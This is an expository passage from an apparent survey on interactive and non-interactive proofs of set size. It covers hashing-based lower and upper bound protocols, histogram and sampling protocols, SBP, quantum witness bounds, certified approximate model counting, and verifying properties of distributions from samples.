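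The verifier cannot keep this secret when it finally simulates the reduction, because the prover then sees all the queries of a run and may be able to work out the coins. But by then the verifier knows what share of the queries should be heavy and what share should be light with answer yes. The prover can use the set lower-bound protocol to support a claim that a query is heavy, and a witness to support a yes-answer. If it hides many queries of either kind, the totals fall short of the expected shares.

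This method needs a non-adaptive reduction, advice, and private coins during the measuring stage. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that, under these conditions, a reduction from an NP-complete problem would again collapse the polynomial hierarchy to the third level. Their theorem also covers one-way functions, because earlier work had turned inverting a function into a yes-or-no problem.

### Generating the statistics instead of trusting them

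In *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (2006), Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues removed the advice by working with one-way functions directly. The verifier picks a random x and computes y = f(x). Then y is a random instance of the inversion problem, and x is a secret random member of the set of inputs that f maps to y.

A function with several inputs per output creates a separate difficulty because the prover can choose which input to return. Suppose f sends exactly two inputs to each output. A contrived reduction could toss 20 extra coins, make 20 extra queries, and fail only if every answer is the input, first or second, that the corresponding coin picked. This happens about once in a million runs with any fixed oracle, but a prover who sees the coins can make it happen every time.

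The verifier therefore has to force the prover to answer as one fixed oracle would. For each query y, the verifier draws a hash function whose target cell should contain between 1,000 and 2,000 of the inputs that lead to y. The prover sends all of these inputs, and the alphabetically first one counts as the answer. The verifier can check that each listed input leads to y and falls in the target cell, so the prover can cheat only by leaving inputs out.

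If the verifier knows how many inputs map to y, it knows the average length the list should have. It can't detect one omission from a list, but omissions in many runs lower the average. Akavia and colleagues choose their parameters so that a prover who passes has sent complete lists in at least 96 percent of the runs. With 100-bit strings, ten queries per run and lists of this length, their formula gives ten billion runs, which is polynomial but too many to be practical.

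For a general function, the verifier does not know how many inputs map to y. The prover claims a number for each query and proves that it is not too high. To catch numbers that are too low, the verifier needs to know the average of the logarithms of the true numbers.

When the queries are distributed like f applied to a random input, the verifier can measure this average by generating outputs itself and running Fortnow's protocol on them with its secret inputs. Suppose the average is 40 bits and the verifier rejects any list of claims that averages below 39.97. Apart from sampling error, a prover who cannot overstate can then understate at most 3 percent of the numbers by a factor of 2 or more. Akavia and colleagues call this method confidence by comparison.

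Other query distributions require Bogdanov and Trevisan's hiding method, with outputs of f in place of uniform strings. The verifier again treats heavy queries as ones the oracle fails to invert. An oracle only has to invert half of f's random outputs, so it is allowed to fail on every heavy one. Akavia and colleagues choose the threshold for heaviness at random between 2 and 3, so that few queries are likely to be close enough to it for a small error in the estimate to change whether they count as heavy.

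They proved that if there is a non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to inverting an efficiently computable function, then coNP is contained in AM. This containment needs no advice, so such a reduction would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to the second level instead of the third.

#### The claim about adaptive reductions

The same 2006 paper also had a theorem about size-verifiable functions, for which a prover can show in a constant number of messages exactly how many inputs lead to a given output. Integer multiplication is an example, because the prime factors of a product determine how many pairs of integers multiply to it. The theorem stated that even an adaptive reduction from an NP-hard problem to inverting such a function would put coNP in AM.

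Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues reported a gap in the proof in *Errata for: On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (2010), and said they did not know whether the theorem held. The verifier sends all its hash functions at the start, but the proof requires each one to still be random relative to the query it applies to. In an adaptive reduction, a prover who has seen the hash functions can cheat on one answer to steer the next query towards one whose cell is unusually full. The surplus then offsets omissions in other runs. As in the set lower-bound protocol, the verifier's coins help only if it draws them after the set is fixed.

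The erratum does not affect the theorem about non-adaptive reductions. The theorem about adaptive reductions still holds if each output comes from at most a polynomial number of inputs, because the prover can then list all of them without hashing. In *On Basing Size-Verifiable One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (2014), Bogdanov and Brzuska proved the claim that had been left open.

### Histograms

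Haitner, Mahmoody and Xiao found a way to do the measuring with only public coins. Let f be a public function with 60-bit inputs, such as the function that maps a reduction's coins to its query. The size of an output is the number of inputs that lead to it, and its probability is its size divided by 2^60. The histogram of f shows how the probability is spread over outputs of different sizes.

Suppose the outputs of f come in just three sizes:

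| Class | Inputs per output | Share of all inputs | Number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2^20 | 1/4 | 2^38 |
| Medium | 2^30 | 1/4 | 2^28 |
| Large | 2^40 | 1/2 | 2^19 |

The prover states the three shares, and the verifier checks that they add up to 1. Each share implies a number of outputs, as in the last column. For each class, the prover uses the set lower-bound protocol to show that at least the implied number of outputs have that class's size or larger. The membership test in this protocol requires showing that the set of inputs leading to a given output is large, so the prover runs a second lower-bound protocol inside the first.

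A prover who changes one share has to change another, and at least one of the resulting counts is then too high to prove.

- If it moves a quarter of the probability from large to small, it claims 2^39 small outputs. Only slightly more than 2^38 outputs exist.
- If it moves the small class's quarter to large, it claims 786,432 large outputs, and there are 524,288.
- If it moves a quarter from large to medium, it must show about 537 million outputs of at least medium size. There are about 269 million, and that figure already includes all the large ones.

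The last case shows why a prover gains little by claiming that large outputs are medium. Each large output uses up 1,024 times as many inputs as a medium one but counts only once.

The general argument uses a single equation. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the numbers of outputs with at least 2^20, 2^30 and 2^40 inputs. Then

2^20 · N₁ + (2^30 − 2^20) · N₂ + (2^40 − 2^30) · N₃ = 2^60,

because a large output appears in all three terms and contributes 2^40 in total, a medium one contributes 2^30, and a small one 2^20. The claimed numbers satisfy the same equation, since the claimed shares add up to 1. If every true number is at least as high as the claimed one, none can be higher, or the total would exceed 2^60.

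The lower-bound protocol is only approximate. If it guarantees each number to within 1 percent, any one term can be wrong by at most 1 percent of all inputs. Most functions also have outputs of many sizes, not just three, and a prover can move an output near the edge of its class into the next class. Haitner and colleagues therefore measure the error in a histogram by the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability moved by the distance it moved.

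The method requires a public function that the verifier can compute and a known number of inputs, but no advice or secret member. It bounds the probability in each class from above. This does not bound the number of outputs, because a small share of the inputs could still lead to very many rare outputs.

#### Using a verified histogram

Holenstein and Künzler use the histogram protocol to replace two parts of Bogdanov and Trevisan's proof. First, once the verifier has checked the histogram of the reduction's queries, it can use the histogram to find what share of them should be heavy. Second, the verifier no longer needs secret coins to hide queries. It can sample them publicly and ask the prover for the probability of each one. Lower-bound proofs stop the prover from overstating these probabilities, and the histogram shows how they should be distributed, so the prover cannot understate many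 of them.

Haitner and colleagues then built a sampling protocol. For a function f that the verifier can compute, it gives the verifier an output x with exactly the right probability, along with an estimate of that probability accurate to within a small factor. The protocol also works when the inputs come from a subset with a membership test, provided the verifier already has a reliable figure for the subset's size. Without this requirement, the verifier could take f to be the identity function and use the estimated probability to find the approximate size of any set with a membership test. By the padding argument, that would put coNP in AM.

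With this extension, the verifier can handle some adaptive reductions. After one batch of queries, the relevant subset contains the coin strings consistent with the answers so far, and that batch gives the verifier an estimate of the subset's size. Haitner and colleagues apply the method to statistically hiding commitments, which let someone fix a value without revealing it even to an observer with unlimited computing power. If a reduction with a constant number of query batches could base a constant-round commitment of this kind on an NP-complete problem, coNP would be contained in AM. They obtain weaker consequences for reductions with a polynomial number of batches.

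### Sampling from a distribution that only the prover knows

*A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler 2018, first released in 2013) drops the requirement that the verifier can compute f. The prover holds any probability distribution P over n-bit strings, and the verifier has no description of it. After a constant number of public-coin messages, the verifier outputs a string x and a number p. If the prover is honest, p equals P(x), and the verifier outputs nearly every x with probability close to P(x).

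Holenstein and Künzler show that no protocol can guarantee that p is always close to the true probability that x comes out when the prover may be dishonest. Suppose the prover secretly tosses a coin. On heads it behaves honestly for the distribution that gives the all-zeros and all-ones strings probability 1/2 each, and on tails for the distribution that always gives all zeros. The all-zeros string then comes out with probability 3/4 and the all-ones string with probability 1/4, but on heads the verifier reports 1/2 for whichever string it gets.

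They prove a one-sided guarantee that holds on average. For any prover and any string x,

Σ Pr[verifier outputs (x, p)] / p ≤ 1 + ε + δ,

where the sum runs over all values of p, and ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. The bound excludes some bad runs, which together have probability at most ε. It means that reports of p much smaller than the true probability of x cannot be common. In the coin-tossing example, the all-zeros string contributes (1/4)/(1/2) on heads and (1/2)/1 on tails, which adds up to exactly 1.

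The protocol combines a histogram with hashing.

1. The prover sends a histogram of P, with classes that each cover a narrow range of probabilities.
2. The verifier groups the classes into long blocks separated by gaps. It picks a block with probability equal to its stated share and sends a random hash function.
3. The prover sends all the strings in the block that hash to the target, sorted by class.
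4. The verifier checks that the number of strings in each class fits the histogram and that no string appears twice. It then picks a class according to its share, and a random string x from that class.
5. The prover states the exact probability p of x, which must lie in the range of the class.

The gaps limit what a prover can gain by reporting different probabilities for the same string in different blocks. The verifier can check that x appears only once within a block, but it never sees the prover's answers for the other blocks. Without gaps, the prover could report x with probability 2^−10 in one block and 2^−11 in the next, and the protocol would output x one and a half times as often as the larger report allows. With a gap that separates probabilities by a factor of 1,000, only about one in a thousand outputs of x could come with the smaller report, and the protocol counts those runs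 as bad. The verifier shifts the gaps at random, so a string that falls into a gap in one run can still be output in another.

The verifier needs neither a membership test nor a secret member, but it does not learn the size of a set it chose beforehand. If it asks for a random member of a set S with a million members, the prover can instead follow the protocol honestly for the uniform distribution on a thousand of them. The verifier then receives a member of S with a reported probability of 1/1,000, which is correct for the distribution the prover used but is not evidence that S is small.

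#### Private coins again

Holenstein and Künzler use their protocol to turn private-coin proofs into public-coin ones. For a two-message proof with 1,000 coins, the public-coin verifier uses the sampling protocol to get a question y with a reported probability p, and the prover answers y. The verifier then uses the protocol again to get a coin string R that leads to y, with a reported probability p′. It accepts if p · p′ = 2^−1000, the probability of any particular string of 1,000 uniform coins, and if the original verifier with coins R would have accepted the answer.

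To see why this is sound, suppose the statement is false, and let A(y) be the largest number of coin strings that any answer to y satisfies. Given y and p, the one-sided guarantee limits the chance of getting any particular R with the required p′ to about p′, which is 2^−1000/p. The verifier therefore accepts with probability at most about

Σ Pr[y comes out with report p] · A(y) · 2^−1000 / p,

summed over all y and p. By the same guarantee, the terms for each y add up to at most about A(y) · 2^−1000. Summing over all questions gives the original proof's soundness error. The two uses of the sampling protocol add small factors of 1 + ε + δ, and bad runs add at most 2ε.

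Converting a constant-round proof thus loses only an arbitrarily small constant in completeness and soundness, and the new verifier runs the original verifier once. Haitner and colleagues' sampling protocol would also give a conversion, but the new verifier would have to run the original many times.

The sampling is slow because the verifier's running time is polynomial in n · (1/ε)^(1/δ), and the second factor is 10^20 even for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. The time can stay polynomial as ε shrinks with growing inputs, provided δ is constant. Holenstein and Künzler leave open whether an efficient verifier could make both ε and δ shrink.

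## 2003 to 2026: evidence of set size in a single message

In the protocols described so far, the verifier tosses coins after the set is fixed, and the prover responds to them. A claim about size often comes as a file instead, such as the output of a counting program. The prover has to write the file without knowing what the verifier will test, and it cannot answer questions afterwards.

### Lists of members

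The simplest message is a list of members of S. The verifier checks that the strings are all different and that each passes the membership test. In the running example, where S has either 2^10 or 2^20 members, a list of 1,025 members rules out the smaller size and takes about 13 kilobytes. With a longer list, the verifier can run fewer membership tests. If the prover sends 2,048 different strings and S has only 1,024 members, at least half the strings are outside S, and the probability that twenty randomly chosen strings all pass the test is below one in a million.

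A list of members of S proves only that S is at least as large as the list. If the verifier must reject sets of 10^157 elements, a convincing list would need more than 10^157 entries, which is too many to write. Hashing avoids the long list only if the prover does not choose the cell, but when the proof is a single file, the prover would have to choose it.

### The class SBP

The class MA contains the problems whose yes-answers can be proved with a single message from the prover, which the verifier then checks using random coins. In AM, the verifier tosses the coins before the prover sends its message.

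Böhler, Glaßer and Meister (2003), in *Small Bounded-Error Computations and Completeness*, study a class called SBP, which they had earlier placed between MA and AM. A problem belongs to SBP if every input x defines a set S(x) with a fast membership test that needs no witness, and there are a threshold f(x) that is easy to compute and a constant ε > 0 such that

|S(x)| > (1 + ε) · f(x) if the answer is yes, and

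|S(x)| < (1 − ε) · f(x) if the answer is no.

The running example fits this definition with a threshold of 2^15. The name refers to small probabilities. A program that draws a random 100-bit string and checks whether it belongs to S accepts with probability 2^−80 for the large set and 2^−90 for the small one. The definition requires only that a known threshold separates these probabilities, even though nobody could run the program often enough to notice the difference.

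To see why SBP contains MA, take an MA proof in which the prover's message has 1,000 bits. About 11,800 repetitions of the verifier's check bring the error below 2^−1002. Let r be the total number of coins these repetitions use, and count the pairs of a message and a coin string that make the verifier accept. If the statement is true, a single good message appears in more than (3/4)·2^r of these pairs. If it is false, each of the 2^1000 possible messages appears in fewer than 2^(r−1002), so there are fewer than 2^r/4 pairs in total. The threshold 2^(r−1) separates the two cases.

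SBP lies inside AM because a prover can use the set lower-bound protocol to show that a set's size is above the threshold. If the membership test may use a witness from the prover, the class grows to all of AM. This is because an AM proof amounts to a claim that the set of coin strings to which the prover has a convincing reply is large, and each reply is the witness that its string belongs to the set.

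No input to an SBP problem may fall inside the gap. A formula can have any number of solutions, so theorists state approximate counting as a promise problem, which considers only inputs outside the gap. In that form it is the hardest problem in SBP. Among problems that require a yes or no for every input, SBP may have no hardest one, and Böhler and colleagues construct an oracle relative to which it has none.

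### Quantum witnesses

A quantum state might serve better than a list, because describing a general state of m quantum bits (qubits) takes about 2^m numbers. QMA is the quantum version of MA, in which the prover sends a quantum state and the verifier checks it on a quantum computer. Aaronson, Kothari and colleagues asked whether such a state can prove that a set is large in *Quantum Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting via Laurent Polynomials* (2019). Their verifier can access S only through a membership test, which it can query on a superposition of many strings.

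Let N be the number of strings, and suppose the verifier must distinguish a set of at least 2w members from one of at most w. If the state has m qubits and the verifier makes T queries, then, up to a constant factor,

T · m ≥ min(w, √(N/w)).

If N = 2^100 and w = 2^20, then √(N/w) is 2^40, so the product T · m must be at least about 2^20, or a million. This bound would still allow a protocol with a thousand qubits and a thousand queries. In a revised version under the same title, Aaronson, Kothari and colleagues (2020) ruled that out by proving that either m is at least on the order of w or T is at least on the order of √(N/w). For these values, a protocol needs roughly a million qubits or a trillion queries.

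Two simple methods come close to these limits. In one, the prover lists 2w members, which takes 26 megabytes in this case, and the verifier tests a few at random. In the other, the verifier ignores the prover and runs a quantum counting algorithm that makes about √(N/w) queries. An ordinary computer working alone would need about N/w queries, or 2^80 in this case.

#### Two sets at once

Earlier lower bounds for QMA all worked by showing that a problem is hard even for SBQP, the quantum version of SBP. This approach fails for approximate counting, because an SBQP program can query one random string and accept if it belongs to S. Aaronson and colleagues therefore consider the claim that two sets are both large. A QMA prover can send a witness for each set, but the combined claim is hard for SBQP.

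This is because the program's average acceptance probability on sets of sizes x and y is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. After rescaling, it must be at least 2 when both sets have at least 2w members, and between 0 and 1 when either has at most w. If x = 2wt and y = 2w/t, both sets have 2w members at t = 1. At t = 2 the second set has shrunk to w members, and the polynomial must stay between 0 and 1 from there until the first set contains all N strings. A polynomial that stays between 0 and 1 over this range but reaches 2 just outside it must have degree at least on the order of √(N/w). These limits are guaranteed only when the set sizes are whole numbers, which weakens the bound to the minimum of w and √(N/w).

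A QMA protocol with m qubits and T queries yields an SBQP program with about mT queries, which gives the 2019 product bound. The sharper bound uses further properties of the SBQP programs obtained this way.

#### Small sets and real sets

Aaronson and colleagues say that a lower bound on queries is easy to prove for claims that a set is small. Suppose a state convinces the verifier that a set S has only w members. If w more strings are added to S at random and the prover sends the same state, the verifier notices the change only if its queries find the added strings, which takes on the order of √(N/w) quantum queries. This holds for a witness of any length. Even a complete list of S does not help, because the verifier cannot tell that it is complete.

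These results concern a verifier that can only query S. In practice, a set comes with a formula or program that defines it, and a proof can use that description. For example, if 80 independent parity equations on 100 bits define S, linear algebra shows that S has exactly 2^20 members. The theorem therefore gives an oracle relative to which QMA does not contain SBP, but whether QMA contains SBP without an oracle remains open. If P = NP, every problem in SBP can be solved in polynomial time, so proving that QMA does not contain SBP without an oracle would also prove that P and NP differ.

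There is even reason to expect the opposite. Aaronson and colleagues note that NP, MA, SBP and AM are all the same class under plausible assumptions about replacing random bits with computed ones. A generator would then stretch short seeds into hash functions and targets, with few enough seeds for the verifier to try them all. The prover's file would list a member of S for each cell that contained one, and the verifier would accept if most cells did. A plain file could therefore prove that a set is large without any random coins. It would not help prove that a set is small, because the prover has nothing to write down that would show a cell is empty.

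### Counting with parity constraints

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe ApproxMC as the state-of-the-art algorithm for approximate model counting, which means estimating how many solutions a logical formula has. ApproxMC uses the same hashing idea as the protocols but replaces the unlimited prover with a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions of formulas.

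ApproxMC adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each one requires a randomly chosen set of variables to contain an odd number of ones, or an even number. A constraint corresponds to one column of the matrix H and one bit of the target, so 14 constraints pick out one of 2^14 cells. The solver finds a solution in the cell, adds a condition that excludes it, and searches again. If the number of solutions passes a fixed limit, ApproxMC adds more constraints to make the cell smaller. Otherwise it finds every solution in the cell and multiplies their number by the number of cells.

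If the formula has 2^20 solutions and the counter uses 14 constraints, the cell contains 64 solutions on average. By Chebyshev's inequality, it contains between 32 and 96 with probability at least 15/16, so the estimate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true number. Taking the median of eleven runs reduces the chance of a worse error to less than one in 36,000. With other settings, ApproxMC guarantees an estimate within any chosen factor 1 + ε, with any chosen probability below 1.

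### Certifying a run

A user who doesn't trust the counter needs evidence that it counted the cell correctly. *Approximate Model Counting* (Tan and Yang, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that ApproxMC's estimates have the promised accuracy, and derives from it a verified program that checks the results of untrusted implementations. The proof about the algorithm needs to be done only once, but the checker also needs evidence for each run that the solver's answers were right.

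In the example above, if the solver finds 64 solutions in the cell, it can list them in 800 bytes, and the checker can quickly test that each satisfies the formula and the 14 constraints. This shows that the cell has at least 64 solutions. To show that it has no others, the solver must prove that the formula and the constraints have no solution once the 64 listed ones are excluded. This is a coNP claim, and such claims probably have no short proofs in general.

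The solver can still write a long proof, called a refutation, which is a sequence of conditions that ends in a contradiction. Each condition follows from earlier ones by a step that is easy to check. If NP and coNP differ, every refutation format has formulas whose shortest refutations grow faster than any polynomial.

A refutation lets the prover show that a cell is empty, which it could not do in the set lower-bound protocol. With 15 random constraints, the cell is usually empty if S has 2^10 members and rarely empty if it has 2^20. A refutation of the formula with these constraints is therefore evidence that S is small, and the verifier needs no secret random member of S. However, the refutation may be too long to write or check.

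#### Counting a network's errors

Yang and colleagues apply certified counting to binarized neural networks, in which each neuron outputs a single bit. A neuron multiplies each input by 1 or −1, adds the results and a fixed number, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. Yang and colleagues count the adversarial inputs, which differ from a given input in at most a certain number of bits and make the network give a different output.

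Running the network tests whether an input belongs to the set, but there can be too many inputs to test them all. An image of 784 black or white pixels, for example, has about 2.5 trillion variants that differ from it in at most five pixels. Yang and colleagues argue that asking only whether an adversarial input exists may reveal little, because trained networks can be expected to have some.

Translating a neural network of a few hundred neurons into an ordinary logical formula can produce millions of variables. Yang and colleagues avoid this by building neurons into the solver, the refutation format and the checker. On their benchmarks, this approach fully certified 86 percent of the counting queries, compared with 4 percent for the best existing method, and ran 218 times faster than the existing baseline. When the solver had to prove that no adversarial input exists, it certified 99 percent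 of queries, compared with 62 percent.

The certificates also exposed a bug in their solver, which they fixed. Yang and colleagues describe earlier solver-based methods as limited to toy networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. They also say that no fully verified proof checker exists for the tools that analyse ordinary neural networks.

### Who draws the constraints

Tan and Yang's checker assumes access to trusted randomness. Without it, a prover could choose constraints that give a false estimate, and every step of the certificate would still be correct.

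Suppose every member of S begins with a 1. The constraint that the first bit is 0 leaves a cell that a solver can quickly prove empty, so the prover could make a large set look empty. The prover could also make S look too large by using the constraint that the first bit is 1. This removes no members, but the counter doubles its estimate for every constraint, as if each had removed about half of them. Fourteen constraints that every member satisfies would inflate the estimate by a factor of 16,384.

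As in the set lower-bound protocol, the constraints must therefore come from random bits drawn after the formula is fixed, which the prover can neither control nor predict. If a public source supplies these bits, the prover can work alone and publish a file that anyone can check, but the bits then replace the verifier's first message.

An error rate of one in 36,000 may be too high if the prover can try again, either by choosing among many random strings or by rewriting the formula in an equivalent form and asking for new constraints. Taking the median of more runs solves this, since for odd r the median of r runs is outside the range given above with probability below 2^−r. With 81 runs, even a prover with a billion attempts has less than a one in 10^15 chance of getting a bad estimate accepted.

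### Certificates without randomness

Meel, Chakraborty and Akshay (2023), in *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting*, argue that the result of a single run of a randomized counter cannot be meaningfully certified. The counter may have drawn unlucky constraints, and then even a perfect record of the run supports a wrong estimate. Tan and Yang's checker still carries this risk but comes with a proof that it is small if the randomness is good. Meel and colleagues remove the randomness by having the counter search for hash functions whose properties guarantee the estimate.

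For the upper bound they use Sipser's certificate, the list of hash functions that together separate every solution from the rest.

The lower bound uses m + 1 functions with m-bit values, chosen so that every one of the 2^m cells contains a member of S under at least one function. Each member covers at most m + 1 cells, so S has at least 2^m/(m + 1) members. If S has 2^20 members, 18 functions that cover all 2^17 cells are guaranteed to exist. They fit in about 4 kilobytes and prove that S has at least 7,282 members. A set of 1,024 members could cover only 18,432 of the 131,072 cells.

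Both certificates are short, but neither is easy to check. For the lower bound, the auditor must confirm that for every cell there is a solution, whereas the interactive verifier tests only one random cell. Meel and colleagues therefore give the auditor an oracle for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In practice, a solver for formulas with "for every" and "there is" conditions would replace the oracle, so they measure how hard an audit is by the number of variables in the formula the solver must decide.

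For an original formula with n variables, auditing Stockmeyer's algorithm takes a formula with on the order of n² log² n variables. Meel and colleagues give a second algorithm that needs on the order of n² variables and a third that needs on the order of n log n. Both make the counting harder, since they use an oracle from the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. The second saves no variables at realistic sizes, because the constants in its proof bring the total to about 17,400 · n². For n = 1,000 that is about 17 billion variables, while Stockmeyer's algorithm needs a few hundred million at most.

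The third result depends on a formula that misstates the upper-bound certificate. The certificate requires each solution to be alone in its cell under some single function, but the printed formula requires only that any two solutions have different values under at least one function, which is a much weaker condition. Eleven functions with 11-bit values output 121 bits in total, enough to copy an entire 100-bit string, so they could pass the printed check even if S contained all 2^100 strings.

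The natural fix is to let the auditor look for a different colliding solution for each function. This can take on the order of n² log² n variables, which cancels the saving. The lower-bound check still needs only about 2n log n variables, or 20,000 for n = 1,000, so the upper-bound check is again the larger one.

Exact model counters can also produce certificates without randomness. The counter d4 rewrites a formula as a circuit from which the number of solutions follows by arithmetic. Counts add where the circuit splits solutions into separate cases and multiply where it combines parts that share no variables. For example, "x or y" has two solutions with x = 1 and one with x = 0 and y = 1, for a total of three.

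The certificate must show that every solution of the circuit satisfies the formula, and it must include a refutation to show that the circuit misses none of the formula's solutions. *count-catcher* (2026) presents a tool that turns such certificates into theorems in Lean, a system for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user then has to trust only Lean's proof-checking core and the compiler and runtime that execute the checks. Generating the refutation takes longer than counting the solutions with d4, and it limits which counts the tool can prove. The paper suggests having the counter write the refutation during its search, so that a separate program would not have to reconstruct it afterwards.

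## 2017 to 2026: when the verifier has only samples

In the protocols so far, the verifier has had a description of the set, such as a formula or a circuit. But someone considering buying a dataset may have only a few records from it. In that setting, the verifier can draw independent samples from an unknown probability distribution D over N items, and the prover knows D completely. The verifier has no membership test, because an item missing from its samples may still be one that D can produce.

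In *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, Chiesa and Gur (2017) started the study of interactive proofs about unknown distributions. They count the samples the verifier draws and the bits the two parties exchange, and put no limit on computing time.

The support of D is the set of items with positive probability, and the support size is the number of items in it. A verifier cannot determine the support size exactly from samples. If D gives one item a probability of 1 − 10^−12 and spreads the rest over a million others, a verifier who draws a thousand samples will almost certainly see the same item every time. The verifier can therefore check claims about D only up to differences that involve very little probability.

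The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of items. The uniform distribution over all N items is at distance 1/2 from the uniform distribution over half of them, because that half has probability 1/2 under the first and 1 under the second. D is ε-far from a property if its distance from every distribution with the property is at least ε. The verifier must accept if D has the property and reject if D is ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. Researchers call this task testing when there is no prover.

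For a fixed ε, testing whether D is uniform over all N items takes on the order of √N samples, and estimating the support size within a constant factor takes on the order of N/log N. When N = 10^12, the uniformity test takes about a million samples and the support-size estimate takes tens of billions.

### A sample is a secret random member

Suppose that D is uniform on its support S, a set of 100-bit strings with either 2^10 or 2^20 members. A sample that the verifier keeps secret is a random member of S, which is all that Fortnow's set upper-bound protocol requires. With 15-bit hashes, eleven samples again bring the chance of error below one in two million. Eleven samples would also be enough if the sizes were 2^500 and 2^510, so a prover can show that a support is small with very little work by the verifier.

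The prover now has trouble showing that S is large. In the set lower-bound protocol, the prover names a string, but the verifier can no longer test whether that string is in S. The prover can therefore name any of the roughly 2^85 strings in the target's cell, whether or not it is in S. The verifier could draw samples until the named string came up, but this would take |S| samples on average.

No other protocol avoids this problem. Suppose S consists of 2^10 random strings. A cheating prover adds random strings to S to form a set T of 2^20 strings, then behaves as an honest prover would if D were uniform on T. From the verifier's point of view, S is a random subset of T, so its samples look like samples from T unless one of them repeats. Eleven samples form 55 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/1,024, so the chance of a repeat is at most about 5 percent. A verifier who draws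 eleven samples and accepts true claims with probability 0.99 therefore accepts this false one with probability at least 0.93.

Repeats become likely after about √|S| samples, and by then the verifier can estimate |S| without the prover. Among 100 samples, it expects about five matching pairs if S has 2^10 members and 0.005 if S has 2^20. By the same argument, proving that S has 2^510 members rather than 2^500 takes on the order of 2^250 samples, or about 10^75.

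Chiesa and Gur prove a bound of this kind for the claim that D is uniform over all N items. Only one distribution is uniform, so the verifier already knows what an honest prover would say and can simulate the prover itself. The simulated prover convinces the verifier if D is uniform but fails if D is far from uniform, because then no prover can succeed. Any protocol for verifying uniformity therefore gives a test that uses the same number of samples and no prover. Testing uniformity takes on the order of √N/ε² samples, so verifying it does too, however long the proof is.

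#### Distributions that are not uniform on their support

A prover can show that the support is small even if D is uneven. Chiesa and Gur give a protocol for the claim that at most N/2 items have positive probability. The prover lists these items, and the verifier draws samples and rejects if any is missing from the list. If D is ε-far from every distribution on N/2 items, then every list of N/2 items leaves out at least ε of the probability. The chance that 14/ε samples are all on the list is then less than one in a million. Without a prover, the verifier would need on the order of N/log N samples.

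Fortnow's protocol can replace the list, which takes about N log N bits. For any fixed matrix H, the prover still has at most 2^b possible replies. If D is ε-far from every distribution on at most 2^b items, these replies have total probability at most 1 − ε under D, so the prover names the sample with at most that probability. For ε = 0.1, the prover passes 140 runs in a row with probability below one in a million. If the support has at most 2^(b−20) items, an honest prover fails any of the 140 runs with probability at most about one in 7,500.

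### Proving that a distribution is not uniform

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Verification of Statistical Properties*. They point out that a data seller has little reason to prove that its data are uniform, since the buyer could generate uniform data for free. A seller is more likely to want to show that D is far from uniform, which takes a constant number of samples.

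1. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads it draws a sample from D, and on tails it picks one of the N items uniformly at random. It sends the item to the prover.
2. The prover says whether the coin came up heads or tails.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

The prover's best strategy is to say "heads" whenever the item is at least as likely under D as under the uniform distribution. The prover is then right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the distance between D and uniform. This probability is three quarters if D is uniform over half the items and one half if D is uniform over all of them. If the verifier repeats the protocol 443 times and accepts when at least five eighths of the answers are right, the chance of rejecting in the first case and the chance of accepting in the second are each below one in a million.

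In the running example, a support of 2^10 strings and one of 2^20 are both at distance almost 1 from uniform over all 100-bit strings, but hashing separates them. The verifier announces H and replaces each string with its 15-bit hash value. A support of 2^10 covers at most 1/32 of the hash values, so the prover can be right with probability at least 0.98. With a support of 2^20, the hash values are close to uniform (within distance 0.09 on average over H), and the prover is right with probability at most 0.55. Proving that the hashed distribution is far from uniform is therefore another way to prove that a support is small.

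Without a prover, a tester can turn a test for uniformity into a test for non-uniformity by exchanging "accept" and "reject". With a prover the two tasks differ, because the prover helps only with the claim being proved. Canonne and colleagues extend the easier task, proving that D is far from uniform, to any family of distributions that the verifier could learn from few samples, such as those whose probabilities never increase along an ordered list of items. The verifier first learns a distribution E from samples of D, assuming that D belongs to the family. If E is far from the family, the verifier accepts. Otherwise it asks the prover to show that D is far from E. Proving that D belongs to such a family still takes on the order of √N samples if the family contains the uniform distribution.

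The protocol also reveals little about the data, since the prover only guesses the result of a coin flip that the verifier already knows. To get a formal zero-knowledge guarantee, Canonne and colleagues have the verifier combine several samples into each question, so that an honest prover is almost never wrong.

#### Samples and circuits

When the verifier has only samples, and not a public circuit that samples a set evenly, verifying that a distribution D is uniform takes about √N samples. Canonne and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound for a known transformation, which turns two circuits whose output distributions are far apart into two whose distributions are close, and vice versa. If the transformation worked from a few samples, the verifier could apply it to D and the uniform distribution, and a prover could then show that D is uniform by showing that the two new distributions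 are far apart. That would take a constant number of steps and far fewer than √N samples, so the transformation must need more than a few samples.

The transformation must therefore use the circuits themselves. Canonne and colleagues trace the difficulty to a step that turns a difference in entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) into a distance. Any version of this step that uses only samples of n-bit strings needs on the order of 2^(n/2) samples.

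### Undoing a random shift

Chiesa and Gur's best-known protocol tests whether D is isolated, meaning that when the items are numbered from 1 to N, no two consecutive items both have positive probability. Without a prover, the verifier generally has to draw both members of some consecutive pair, which becomes likely only at around √N samples. Chiesa and Gur prove that testing without a prover requires this many, up to logarithmic factors. With a prover, a number of samples proportional to 1/ε is enough.

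1. The verifier draws the samples and tosses a coin for each. On heads it adds 1 to the sample's number. It sends the resulting numbers to the prover.
2. The prover sends back the original samples.
3. The verifier accepts if they are all correct.

Suppose the support is {3, 7, 12} and the verifier sends 8. The original must have been 7, because 8 is not in the support. An honest prover can always work this out if D is isolated. If 8 were also in the support, it could be an unshifted 8 or a shifted 7, and the prover would have to guess.

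The prover's chance of error on one sample is at least

½ · Σ min(D(j), D(j + 1)),

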